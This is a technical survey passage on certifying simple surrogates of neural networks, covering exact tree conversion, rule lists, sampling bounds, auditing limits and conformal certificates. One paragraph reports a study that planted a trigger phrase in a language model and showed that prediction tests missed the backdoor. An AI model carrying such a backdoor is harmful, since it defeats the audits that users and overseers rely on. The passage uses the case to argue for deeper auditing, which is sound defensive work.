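Any ReLU network that outputs a label can be converted into a tree with slanted tests that gives the same label for every input. For N, the root tests whether x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, which determines whether the hidden unit is on. If the unit is off, the label is 0. If it is on, a second node tests whether x1 + x2 exceeds 1. This tree has three leaves, one more than necessary, because it follows the steps of the network's calculation rather than only matching its labels.

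Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, built such trees for networks that drive a simulated car up a hill or balance a pole on a cart. Their algorithm starts with all possible inputs at the root and treats each node as follows:

1. If a hidden unit is on for some inputs that reach the node and off for others, split on that unit, starting with the earliest layer.
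2. If no such unit remains, every score is a linear function of the input. If more than one action can have the highest score, split on the difference between two of the scores.
3. Otherwise, make the node a leaf with the one action that always wins.

The researchers call the results *soft decision trees*, which pass each weighted sum through a smooth function. The researchers then compare the function's output with 0.5, which is the same as checking the sign of the sum, so the trees behave like ordinary decision trees with slanted splits.

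Before each split, linear programs check that both sides contain at least one input point, which keeps the tree from growing impossibly large. With two input variables, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. Since 32 lines cut the plane into at most 529 pieces, a first layer of 32 units can produce at most 529 of its more than four billion on/off patterns. With four input variables, the maximum is 41,449, and with 30, nearly all the patterns can occur. Chang and colleagues' bound on the tree's size grows as a power of the widest layer's width, with an exponent equal to the number of input variables times the number of layers.

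Their networks took the state variables as inputs, two for the car and four for the pole, and every conversion took less than a minute. The trees for the pole grew faster than those for the car. The researchers then timed the verification of each network and its tree, computing the system's reachable states one or two steps at a time. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole. A formula for the tree relates the input directly to the action, whereas a formula for the network needs extra variables for the hidden units.

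Because the tree and the network are equal, an engineer can verify the tree and run the network. This would be unsafe if the tree matched only 98% of sampled decisions. The speedup has limits, but they depend on the length of the run. Verifying a whole run of the car in a single query took more than 60,000 seconds for runs longer than 38 steps, even for a network with one hidden unit. The network's three-leaf tree reached the same time limit after 64 steps.

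These trees are meant for solvers, and people can read them only in special cases. With two state variables, a user can draw the leaves as coloured areas on a plane, though Chang and colleagues' drawings became more intricate as the networks got deeper. *Towards formal explainability* describes a similar conversion that also removes paths no input can follow, and it uses two-dimensional slices to show the decision boundaries of networks with more inputs. No known conversion is fast and produces a small tree for every network. Such a conversion would let anyone check a rule quickly by going through the leaves, and rule checking is coNP-complete.

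### Keeping only the branches that the data use

Using data to decide which branches to remove takes less computation. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that runs a data set through the network and records which hidden units are on for each row. It then builds a tree with one level per hidden unit, including only the branches that at least one row follows. Each leaf stores the network's linear formula for its on/off pattern.

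The tree's outputs equal the network's on the data set, up to rounding, but the tree may not cover the whole region. If no row had x1 + x2 at most 0.5, the tree for N would lack the branch where the hidden unit is off, and it would give no answer for an eighth of the square. Each leaf's formula is exact for every input with the same on/off pattern, including inputs that were not in the data, so a user could certify the part of the region that the existing leaves cover. Monke and colleagues point out that removing only impossible patterns would make the tree exact for unseen inputs too, but would take much more time and memory.

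The trees for eight networks with two hidden layers of 8 and 4 units had between 39 and 398 nodes. The tree for a network with 64 and 32 hidden units, trained to predict types of forest cover, had 7,638,684 nodes, or about 13 for each of the data set's 581,012 rows. Monke and colleagues consider their trees too complex to understand, and they use the leaf formulas to calculate how much each feature contributes to an output.

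Exactness also makes some of the small trees larger than the learned function requires. One of the eight networks had learned |x| almost perfectly. Two linear formulas describe |x|, but the tree had 39 nodes. Another network had learned a linear function of three features, with a mean squared error below one in a million, and its tree had 48 nodes. A single on/off pattern takes up only about a dozen nodes, so this network uses several patterns to compute what is very nearly one formula. An exact surrogate has to reproduce such incidental results of training, whereas a linear surrogate with a small certified ε can omit them.

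### Exact rule lists for categorical data

When every feature has a few possible values, an exact surrogate doesn't need slanted tests. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a ReLU network into rules such as "if the colour is red and the size is big, the tomato is ripe". For each unit in the first layer, the algorithm lists the combinations of feature values that settle whether the unit is on, along with the unit's resulting linear formula. For each unit in the next layer, it combines the rules of the incoming units, discards contradictions such as a tomato that is both red and yellow, and extends the remaining rules until they settle whether that unit is on. It repeats this layer by layer up to the output.

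Lal and Mithal tested networks with two hidden layers of 6 and 3 units. They divided numerical features into three bins before training, so the rules cover every input the network can receive. The full list has rules for the positive label, and any input that matches none of them is negative. They also made a shorter list by dropping every rule that matched no training example.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in the full list | Rules in the short list | Fidelity of the short list on test data | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
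|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Even for networks with nine hidden units, the exact lists are too long to read in full, though each rule is readable. Part of the length comes from a shortcut that makes rules quick to combine: a rule that names a value for one feature must also name a value for every earlier feature. In the adult income data, the first five features have three values each, so a condition on the sixth feature alone can turn into 3⁵ = 243 separate rules.

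The last column shows the risk of using data to shorten a rule list. On the nursery and car data, the short lists match the network on only about half of the test examples that the network gets wrong, which are the examples that someone looking for faults most wants to understand. However, every remaining rule is still true of the network, so a short list can disagree with the network only when it gives a negative answer.

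### One tree for a whole ensemble

Sometimes a single tree is too crude to pass the check, but an ensemble of trees passes. The user can then convert the ensemble into one tree that gives the same outputs, and the certificate also applies to that tree.

Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen (2025), in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, turn a random forest into a single decision tree by stacking its trees. They replace each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second tree, then each leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. Each path through the final tree gives one prediction from every tree in the forest, and combining these gives the forest's prediction.

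Suppose one tree tests whether x1 exceeds 0.5, another tests whether x2 exceeds 0.5, and the ensemble outputs 1 only if both conditions hold. Stacking the trees gives four leaves, labelled 0, 0, 0 and 1. Two of the leaves labelled 0 share a parent, so they merge, leaving three. Without such simplifications, stacking ten trees with eight leaves each would give over a billion leaves, but many of the paths contain contradictory conditions and can be cut. Murtovi and colleagues report that their method is more than ten times faster than earlier methods of this kind and produces trees of similar size.

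Vidal and Schiffer's born-again tree algorithm is designed to find the smallest decision tree that matches a tree ensemble, rather than to convert the ensemble quickly. The ensemble's thresholds divide the region into a grid of cells, and the ensemble gives the same answer throughout each cell. If all the cells in a box share an answer, one leaf is enough for that box. Otherwise, the smallest tree for the box consists of a split and the smallest trees for its two sides, so a program can start with small boxes and work up to the whole region. But the number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of features and thresholds.

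### Three ways depth can depend on accuracy

The unit square needs ten times as many leaves for each further factor of ten in accuracy. Other combinations of classifier and tests might be expected to behave in many different ways. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, proved that, for the depth of the tree, there are only three possibilities. They fix a classifier with two labels and a set of allowed tests, and measure disagreement as the probability that the tree and the classifier differ on an input drawn from some distribution. Exactly one of these statements is then true:

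- **Out of reach.** Under some distribution, no tree gets the disagreement below a certain level, however deep it is.
- **Reachable without a uniform bound.** Trees can reach any accuracy under any distribution, but no limit on their depth that depends only on the accuracy works for all distributions.
- **Constant depth.** One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

The theorem requires the tests to have finite *VC dimension*, meaning there is a limit to how many points they can label in every possible way. Thresholds on single features and slanted splits both meet this condition if the number of features is fixed. Without it, depth in the last case may grow with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted disagreement.

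Bressan and colleagues illustrate the three cases with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. The classifier outputs 1 inside the disc and 0 outside. If the tests can use only the horizontal coordinate, they can't distinguish the centre from a point directly above it that lies outside the disc. When each of these two points is drawn with probability 1/2, every tree built from such tests is wrong half the time.

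If a decision tree's tests can use any straight line, the tree can enclose the disc in a polygon and reach any desired accuracy. But when the input distribution is concentrated in a thin ring around the disc's edge, a polygon with few sides makes many mistakes. A thinner ring requires a polygon with more sides, and therefore a deeper tree, so no fixed depth limit works for every distribution.

The last version leaves a gap around the disc in which any answer is acceptable. This gap plays the same role as a margin band. A polygon whose boundary lies within the gap has no errors under any distribution. For a disc of radius 1, eight sides are enough if the gap is 0.1 wide, and 23 if it is 0.01 wide.

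The network N with single-feature tests is like the disc with no gap. Suppose 1,000 pairs of points lie along the diagonal, with one point of each pair just above it and the other just below. If the points in each pair are close enough together, a threshold on x1 or x2 can separate at most one pair. The 50-leaf column tree has 49 splits, so at least 951 pairs stay together in a leaf, and the tree is wrong about one point in each. It agrees with N on 99% of the square but is wrong on at least 47.5% of these points. More leaves would help, but any fixed number of leaves fails if there are enough pairs along the diagonal. With a margin band, the same column tree has no errors under any distribution.

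The proof shows why the required depth is either constant or has no uniform bound. If, under every distribution, some tree of a fixed depth beats coin-tossing by a fixed amount, then a majority vote over a fixed number of such trees can label any finite set of inputs correctly. Stacking these trees gives a single tree, also of fixed depth, that computes the vote. A large enough random set of inputs represents the distribution to any desired accuracy, so the same depth is enough for all accuracies. If instead every fixed depth fails under some distribution, then for any proposed limit on depth, some mixture of those distributions requires a deeper tree.

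### Why constant depth is not a certificate

Even at constant depth, the tree is guaranteed to agree with the classifier only on average, and it may change with the distribution or the required accuracy. Bressan and colleagues show this with a classifier that outputs 1 for the number 0 and 0 for every positive whole number. Each allowed test checks whether the input lies between 1 and some n. Suppose 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has probability 1/4, 2 has probability 1/8, and so on. A tree with a single test outputs 0 for the numbers from 1 to n and 1 for everything else. It is wrong only on numbers above n, whose total probability is 1/2^(n+1), so a tree of depth 1 can reach any accuracy short of 100% if n is large enough.

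But no finite tree is right everywhere. A finite tree has a largest n among its tests, and every number above that n gets the same test results as 0. The tree therefore gives 0 and those larger numbers the same answer, which is wrong either for 0 or for the larger numbers.

A certificate over a region requires a single tree that is right at every point. Such a tree also works under every distribution on the region, so its depth is a constant that satisfies the theorem. But the existence of a constant that satisfies the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a tree exists, as the example of the whole numbers shows. The theorem is about which trees exist, and Bressan and colleagues leave open how much data or computation it takes to find them.

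### Searching for the best compromises

A user without a fixed size in mind can compute several good surrogates and compare them. A surrogate is *Pareto-optimal* if no other candidate is at least as good in both size and agreement and better in one of them. For single-feature trees on the unit square, the lowest possible disagreement with L leaves is 1/(2L), so the best tree of each size is Pareto-optimal. If the user also allows slanted tests and counts only leaves, the exact two-leaf tree is better than all the larger ones. If the user penalizes slanted tests for being harder to read, some of the larger trees may still be Pareto-optimal.

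Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, automate this search for decision diagrams of limited size. They translate the problem into *weighted MaxSAT*, in which a solver must satisfy every hard clause and earns points for each soft clause it satisfies. The hard clauses ensure that the diagram is valid. The diagram earns points for each sampled input on which it matches the network, for using tests the user prefers, and for leaving nodes unused. The method divides up the range of possible scores to find a diagram for every Pareto-optimal combination of correctness and readability. Maximizing a single weighted total would generally miss some of these combinations.

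Their example is a monitor that decides when an aircraft can trust its camera to follow the centre line of a runway. Three of the resulting diagrams had these scores:

| Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.94 | 0.71 |

The middle diagram scores 0.04 lower on correctness than the most correct one, but 0.18 higher on readability. According to this diagram, the camera is reliable in the morning if the aircraft starts within 2.5 metres of the centre line, and at any time of day if it starts within 0.5 metres. A tool that returned only the most correct diagram would have left this one out.

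Torfah and colleagues measure correctness by sampled fidelity because they assume they can only observe the network's outputs. They choose the number of samples so that the diagrams are likely to be close to optimal, which is a weaker guarantee than a certificate. Someone with the network's weights can use the search to shortlist candidates and then run a solver on each. Ranking the candidates by the certified share of the region, or by the smallest margin at which each one passes, may give a different order from sampled fidelity.

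### Shrinking the region

A user can also choose a smaller region to get a smaller surrogate or closer agreement. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted simple models to a network's labels inside balls of different sizes around a chosen input. As the balls shrank, linear models matched the network on more of the sampled points, and trees needed fewer splits to match it well. On a diabetes data set, linear models also tended to need fewer features in smaller balls.

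The explanation can change with the size of the region. In one example from Poyiadzi and colleagues, the largest ball gave a feature a positive weight, while smaller balls gave it a negative one. Reporting such a weight without its region could therefore mislead readers about the direction of the feature's effect. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue for looking at a range of sizes and, when surrogates are equally simple and faithful, prefer the one with the larger region.

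How much a smaller region helps depends on where it lies. A square around the input (0.9, 0.6) with sides just under 0.5 contains no part of N's boundary, so a single leaf is exact there. But if a square is centred on a point of the diagonal, the diagonal runs from corner to corner however small the square is, and a tree with L leaves still disagrees with N on at least 1/(2L) of the square. Only the margin shrinks, in proportion to the side length. A smaller region makes a curved boundary closer to straight, which helps a linear surrogate, but it doesn't make a slanted boundary parallel to the axes.

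Exact conversion can also produce a smaller tree when the region is smaller. If the user starts Chang and colleagues' algorithm with a box at the root instead of all possible inputs, the algorithm can use its linear programs to discard every branch that the box doesn't reach. For N and the box where both inputs exceed 0.5, the tree shrinks to one leaf.

These savings hold only if the user doesn't need the rest of the original region. Covering the whole region with many local surrogates requires a rule for choosing among them, and the rule and surrogates together form one large surrogate. A bank explaining one decision to one applicant can use a small box around that applicant, but a regulator asking whether any applicant faces a certain kind of rejection needs the whole region.

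## When the network can only be queried

Most of the methods so far use the network's weights, but a bank that rents a credit model from a vendor can often only send inputs and see the outputs. These outputs can refute a claim of agreement but can't prove it. The bank can still obtain statements that hold with high probability. To judge such a statement, a reader needs to know what is random, such as the choice of test inputs, and what the guarantee covers.

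### Searching for the largest cube

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Ecertify, a method for estimating how far from an input a local explanation holds. The user supplies the input, an explanation such as a linear formula g, and a threshold θ. Ecertify searches for the largest cube centred at the input on which the explanation's fidelity never falls below θ. Fidelity here is 1 − |N(x) − g(x)| at a single input x, rather than a share of matching labels.

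The search tests one cube at a time, described by its half-width, the distance from the centre to each face. If a fixed number of queries finds no violation, the search doubles the half-width. Once a cube fails, the search tries the midpoint between the largest half-width that passed and the smallest that failed. It stops after a set number of rounds, ten in the experiments. Each round queries the network only in the part of the cube that earlier rounds haven't accepted.

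For example, the surrogate x1 + x2 − 1 can be tested against N around the centre of the unit square, with θ = 0.75. The two differ by more than 0.25 only where x1 + x2 is below 0.25, so the largest valid cube (here a square) has a half-width of 0.375. A search that starts at a half-width of 0.1 accepts that square and the next one, at 0.2. The square at 0.4 contains a triangle of violations in its lower left corner. If a query lands in the triangle, the search moves back to 0.3 and continues from there. But the triangle fills only 0.26% of the area between the squares at 0.2 and 0.4. If every query misses it, the search accepts a square that is too large.

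Ecertify has three strategies for placing the queries:

- **Uniform.** Spread them at random over the region.
- **Incremental.** Pick random centres and query a small cluster of inputs around each. At each step, double the number of centres and make the clusters smaller.
- **Adaptive.** Start in the same way, but keep only the half of the centres with the lowest fidelity nearby and query more inputs around those. Repeat until one centre is left or a violation turns up.

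### A bound that depends on an unknown share

For the uniform strategy, let Q be the number of queries and F the share of the region whose fidelity is within ε of the worst value. One query misses this share with probability 1 − F, and all Q miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−Q·F). The lowest sampled fidelity is therefore within ε of the true worst value with probability of at least

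1 − exp(−Q·F).

In the square at 0.4, the worst fidelity is 0.7, so the violations are the inputs whose fidelity is within 0.05 of that, and F is 0.0026. A thousand queries have about a 93% chance of finding a violation, and 10,000 are almost certain to find one.

Smaller violations are much harder to find. If they fill one millionth of the region, 10,000 queries have about a 1% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about three million queries. With 20 features, the part of the cube where every feature is in the upper half of its range fills about a millionth of the whole.

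The user doesn't know F, because it depends on the worst fidelity, which the search is meant to find. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F by fitting a smooth curve to the sampled fidelities. For the worst fidelity, they substitute either the lowest sampled fidelity, which gives optimistic bounds, or θ, which is meant to give conservative ones. Neither choice helps if the samples show no sign of the violations. For the rule list in the first section that is wrong only in a tiny corner triangle, a curve fitted to a thousand random inputs would usually indicate a perfect match.

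An alternative from extreme value theory uses the gap between the two lowest sampled fidelities instead of F. With d features, the probability is (1 + gap/ε)^(−d/2), so a gap of a tenth of ε gives 91% for 2 features, 39% for 20 and less than 1% for 100. The formula is also exact only in the limit of infinitely many queries.

A user who prefers not to estimate F can instead use the 3/n bound, which limits the violating share. Because the search can test ten regions, each test should use a tenth of the 5% risk, which raises the bound to about 5.3/n. With 1,000 uniform queries per region, the user can be 95% confident that violations fill at most 0.53% of the final cube. The incremental and adaptive strategies don't draw their queries independently and uniformly, so these bounds don't apply to them.

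If the vendor guarantees a Lipschitz constant L, part of the cube needs no queries. The error of a linear explanation that is exact at the centre is at most (L + the length of its weight vector) × the distance from the centre. For N and x1 + x2 − 1, L and the length of the weight vector are both √2, so the error is at most 0.25 within a distance of about 0.088. This proves agreement to within 0.25 on a square with a half-width of 0.0625, and the search can start from that square.

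### What the Ecertify experiments found

Dhurandhar and colleagues first used an artificial function for which the correct half-width is 1 divided by the number of features. For comparison, they adapted a general-purpose optimiser to the same task. The table gives average half-widths over ten runs with 10,000 queries per region.

| Features | Correct | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | Time, uniform | Time, optimiser |
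|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.1 | 0.4 s | 15 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.6 s | 56 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.6 s | 289 s |

When there are many features, a small error in the half-width causes a large error in the cube's volume. With ten features, a half-width of 0.117 gives a cube with almost five times the correct volume.

Uniform sampling is surprisingly accurate at 1,000 features. Near the centre, the function appears to be the sum of the features, and the explanation appears to be three quarters of that sum. If so, violations in a cube twice as wide as the correct one would occur only near two opposite corners, and a uniform query has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ of landing there. The reported half-width may therefore depend more on the search's starting point and number of rounds than on violations it found.

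On real data, nobody knows the correct half-width. The researchers used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions of boosted trees on two tabular data sets and the predictions of two image networks. LIME's explanations usually held on larger cubes than SHAP's. For one loan applicant, however, SHAP's explanation had a valid cube and LIME's did not, because LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the applicant's own data.

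A certified explanation can also serve several people. On the loan data, reusing explanations took less than 20% of the queries needed to give everyone a separate LIME explanation. But Dhurandhar and colleagues reused an explanation whenever the most important 60% of an applicant's features fell inside the cube. The applicant's other features may fall outside it, in which case the certificate doesn't apply. The researchers measured the fidelity of the reused explanations, and it usually met the threshold.

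### Auditing when someone else chooses the inputs

Ecertify can query any input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor with less access, such as a group of loan applicants who pool the letters they received. The auditor sees a random sample of people, the classifier's decision on each, and the explanation each person received, which consists of a region and a simple classifier for that region.

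An explanation's *local loss* is the share of people in its region whose decisions the simple classifier gets wrong. The auditor sets a threshold γ and wants to estimate the *explainability loss*, the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. The difficulty of estimating it depends on the *locality* λ, the smallest share of the population that falls in any explanation's region.

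Let t be the auditor's tolerance for error. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, for any auditor and almost any continuous distribution of people, some classifier and set of explanations defeat the auditor at least a third of the time if the sample has no more than

c₀ / (t · λ^(1 − c₁t))

people, where c₀ and c₁ are constants. This holds even when every explanation is a box with a single label. For small t, the required sample is thus roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also describe an auditor that succeeds with about 1/t² + 1/(λγ²t²) people, ignoring logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and uses the second half to check the explanations given to the first.

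The lower bound holds because the auditor learns about an explanation only from people in the region it covers. If each region covers 1% of the population, a sample of 10,000 people has about 100 in each, but if each covers a millionth, most explanations' regions contain no one in the sample except the person who received the explanation. The proof constructs classifiers that differ in explanation quality but look identical to an auditor who sees too few people in each region.

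When there are many features, a region can cover far less than a millionth of the data. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the classifier gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere has a ball as its region, it either gets at least a sixth of that region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. This upper bound is one in 19,683 for 10 features and less than one in a billion for 20. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of image classifiers to be similarly local in practice, while anchors on tables with few features can be large enough to audit.

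They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. Just being able to choose the queries would help. An auditor who samples 299 inputs uniformly at random from a box and sees no disagreement can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on at most 1% of the box's volume, even if few real people fall inside it. But those people may be concentrated in the part where the explanation fails.

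The follow-up *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) extends the negative result. It examines how to learn the average label in a neighbourhood around each input, which an auditor needs to check anchors. It proves that a finite sample is enough for any desired accuracy only if two quantities are finite. Both are sizes of sets whose points lie outside each other's neighbourhoods. The first is the size of the largest such set that the possible classifiers can label in every combination. The second is the size of the largest such set in which every point has a neighbour with the opposite label. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the sum of the two.

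The second quantity can be large even if the auditor knows the classifier, because the averages also depend on how people are distributed within each neighbourhood. Suppose the auditor knows N, and the neighbourhoods are the cells of a k by k grid on the unit square. Only the k cells that the diagonal runs through contain both labels, so the second quantity is k. For a similar network with five features, it grows like k⁴. Auditing many small, separate explanations therefore takes a large sample, as in the 2024 result.

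### Learning a surrogate together with its error bound

A user who can choose the queries can also build a surrogate with a guarantee. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) does this with a tool called DeepPAC. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the random choice of samples, and "approximately" to a small share of inputs that the guarantee does not cover.

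The method is called *scenario optimisation*. It draws n random inputs from the region, queries the network on each, and finds the linear formula g and the smallest number λ such that

−λ ≤ g(x) − N(x) ≤ λ at every sampled x.

This is a linear program, because the coefficients of g enter the constraints linearly. If it has v unknowns, counting λ, and

n ≥ (2/p) · (ln(1/δ) + v),

then with probability of at least 1 − δ, the error is at most λ on all but a share p of the region. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes p and δ as two nested layers of probability, and notes that p can be undesirable in safety-critical uses because the constraint holds only for most cases.

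On the unit square, a linear surrogate for N has three coefficients, so v is 4. With p = 1% and δ = 0.1%, the formula requires 2,182 samples. λ would then be slightly below 0.1875, the smallest worst-case error of any linear surrogate, because random samples miss the exact points where the error is largest. If the network behaved differently in a tiny part of the square, the samples would probably miss that part, and the surrogate's error there could be any size.

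The linear program quickly becomes too large as the number of unknowns grows. For digit images with 784 pixels and 10 classes, it has about 7,000 unknowns and more than 630,000 constraints, even with p = 40%, and solving it ran out of memory. DeepPAC therefore fits the coefficients by methods that need less computation, then draws fresh samples to set λ. Because λ is then the only unknown, the formula requires 1,582 samples regardless of the number of features. The calculation behind the 3/n bound requires only 688 for the same p and δ, or 299 for 95% confidence. This calculation also works for a tree or any other finished surrogate.

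Skipping the fresh samples saves time but loses the guarantee. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) fits polynomial surrogates and offers both a PAC bound and an empirical bound that is faster to compute. The experiments use the empirical bound, which covers the training samples but is not PAC-certified for other inputs.

Li and colleagues used DeepPAC to test how far an image's pixels can change before a classifier's label changes. For each rival class, the tool fits a surrogate to that class's lead over the correct class, finds the surrogate's maximum over the region, and adds λ. If the result is negative for every rival, the label stays the same on all but a share p of the region. PROVERO, an earlier statistical tool, uses only the labels. With p = 1%, it usually accepted changes of more than 100 on the 255-point pixel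 scale, although an attack algorithm had found misclassified images at smaller changes. A guarantee for 99% of a region can therefore be true even when an attacker can easily find exceptions. DeepPAC's limits mostly fell between the largest change that a formal verifier had proved safe and the smallest change at which the attack succeeded.

Because the method needs only queries, it works on large and closed networks. For two photograph classifiers with about 26 million parameters each, it gave guarantees for 30 of 50 images on one and 29 of 50 on the other, using 121,600 queries per image. Li and colleagues also tested an image recognition service run by the Chinese company Baidu, using a photograph of a dandelion and 49,600 queries. The surrogate's maximum was above zero, so the method gave no guarantee. When they sent the input at that maximum to the service, it returned the label "sky",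 which confirmed that the input was a real counterexample.

### Probabilistic linear explanations

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study linear explanations of models whose features are all yes-or-no. Each explanation has at most k nonzero weights and must match the model exactly at the input x. For example, if a bank offers an applicant an interest rate of 8%, the explanation might attribute −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to 8.

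The *relevance error* is the average squared difference between the model's output for x and its outputs for other inputs to which the formula gives the same total. It is scaled so that, for a classifier, it equals the share of those inputs that the model labels differently from x. Koriche and colleagues proved that finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error for a neural network is NP^PP-hard. The problem combines a search over sets of features with counting how the network treats all the matching inputs.

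Instead, they minimise the *fidelity error*, the average squared difference between the formula and the model over random neighbours of x, with the same scaling. A parameter σ controls how close the neighbours are to x. At σ = 2, each feature of a neighbour has about a 12% chance of differing from its value in x.

Low fidelity error guarantees low relevance error. A random neighbour matches x on the k chosen features with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, and any neighbour that matches has the same total as x. Wherever the total is the same, the formula gives the model's output for x, so these inputs contribute equally to both errors before averaging. The relevance error is therefore at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error. For k = 5, this factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2.

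If the random sample of neighbours is large enough, the bound holds with high probability for every allowed explanation at once, so the user can choose the best one using the same sample. For k = 5, 100 features, 95% confidence and a sampling tolerance of 0.1 in the fidelity error, the theorem requires about 2.9 million samples. At σ = 2, the bound on the relevance error would still be about 19% even if the sampled fidelity error were zero. About 12,000 fresh samples are enough to check a single finished explanation with the same tolerance and confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages.

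In the experiments, much smaller samples were enough for these explanations to have lower relevance error than LIME's. The guarantee still covers only an average, so the model's outputs may differ greatly between some applicants with the same total.

### Conformal certificates

Conformal methods measure a finished surrogate's errors on further inputs, called calibration inputs, and use them to set an error limit, just as Yajima and Matsui set their threshold from plausibility scores. The error on a new input is then within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

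The 95% is an average over both the calibration set and the next input. For a particular set of 999 calibration inputs, the true share can be lower, and about one set in 20 gives a share below 93.8%. PAC bounds separate these two sources of chance. The methods are closely related, however, since conformal prediction can be written as a scenario program in which the cut-off is the only unknown (*Zono-Conformal Prediction*, 2025). *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares sampling methods and finds that only scenario optimisation produces a predictor and its PAC guarantee together.

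Researchers have started to apply these methods to explanations. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) lets users set the fidelity they want. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose certifying how well an explanation reflects the model's computation and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. Conformal calibration gives a lower limit on the first and an upper limit on the second. The limits hold with a chosen probability for new cases exchangeable with the calibration data, and a weighted version allows for a bounded shift in the inputs.

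They also proved that tests of a model's predictions can't replace such a certificate. For example, suppose N has a third input, x3, which is 0 in all the calibration data and has no effect on N's score. A second network subtracts 2·x3 from that score. The two networks give identical outputs on the data, so every measure of accuracy or coverage is the same for both. If x3 later becomes 1, the second network labels every input 0. In a test on a language model, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase during training. Coverage on clean data stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, while the attack's success rate rose from 39% to 99%.

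They conclude that ruling out this kind of failure before deployment requires access to the model's internals, for example through an audit at the vendor or weights held in escrow. The theorem applies to tests on data like the calibration set, but an auditor who can choose the inputs could set x3 to 1 and see the difference. A trigger phrase is much harder to find this way because there are so many possible phrases.

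### Comparing the guarantees

The surrogate x1 + x2 − 1 differs from N by at most 0.5 on the unit square, with the largest error at the origin. The table shows what a user could establish about the surrogate by different methods. The sampling figures are typical results at 95% confidence.

| Guarantee | What it requires | Result on the unit square |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | the weights, or another proven limit on how the network behaves between samples | the error is at most 0.5 everywhere |
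| High-probability bound on the disagreeing share | 299 random queries | the error exceeds 0.43 on at most 1% of the square |
| High-probability bound on the worst error | 2,400 random queries and a lower limit on F | the error is at most 0.53 everywhere |

To bound the worst error, the user adds 0.05 to the largest sampled error. F is then the share of the square whose error is within 0.05 of the worst. Here F is 0.00125, but the user would have to know F, or a lower limit on it, in advance. For label agreement, the same 299 queries bound the share of inputs with different labels. Both sampling guarantees apply only to the version of the network that answered the queries, so they no longer hold if the vendor updates it.

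Adding features can greatly increase the number of queries needed to bound the worst error, but not the number needed to bound the disagreeing share. Suppose N and the surrogate add up ten features instead of two. Bounding the disagreeing share still takes 299 queries. The worst error is still 0.5, at the origin, but F falls to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so bounding the worst error by uniform sampling would take about 10²⁰ queries. An optimiser can search for the worst error more efficiently, as in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026), but the bound is guaranteed only if the optimiser finds the true maximum, which also gets harder with more features.

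## Using the certificate: proving properties of the network and handling the uncertified part

One way to prove that a network meets a requirement is to prove it for the surrogate, then use the certificate to apply the result to the network. This helps when the surrogate is easier to analyse, as a tree or a short formula usually is. The proof must allow for the remaining difference between the two models, and the result applies to the network only in the region the certificate covers.

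### The transfer rule

Suppose g and N differ by at most ε at every point of R, and the requirement is that N never exceeds a limit c there. If g never exceeds c − ε on R, then for every x in R

N(x) ≤ g(x) + ε ≤ (c − ε) + ε = c,

so N meets the requirement. For a lower limit, g must stay at least ε above it. Violations transfer too, because if g exceeds c + ε at some point, N exceeds c there. If g's maximum is above c − ε but not above c + ε, the user has to reduce ε or check N directly.

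For the example network on the unit square, the surrogate 0.75(x1 + x2) − 0.6875 has ε = 0.1875. Its maximum on the box where both inputs are at most 0.5 is 0.0625, and adding ε proves that N is at most 0.25 there. N's true maximum on the box is 0, but a bound of 0.25 is too loose to prove that N gives label 0 throughout it. Applying the zonotope rule to that box alone gives a tighter surrogate, 0.5(x1 + x2) − 0.625 with ε = 0.125. Its maximum on the box is −0.125, so N is at most 0 there, which proves the label.

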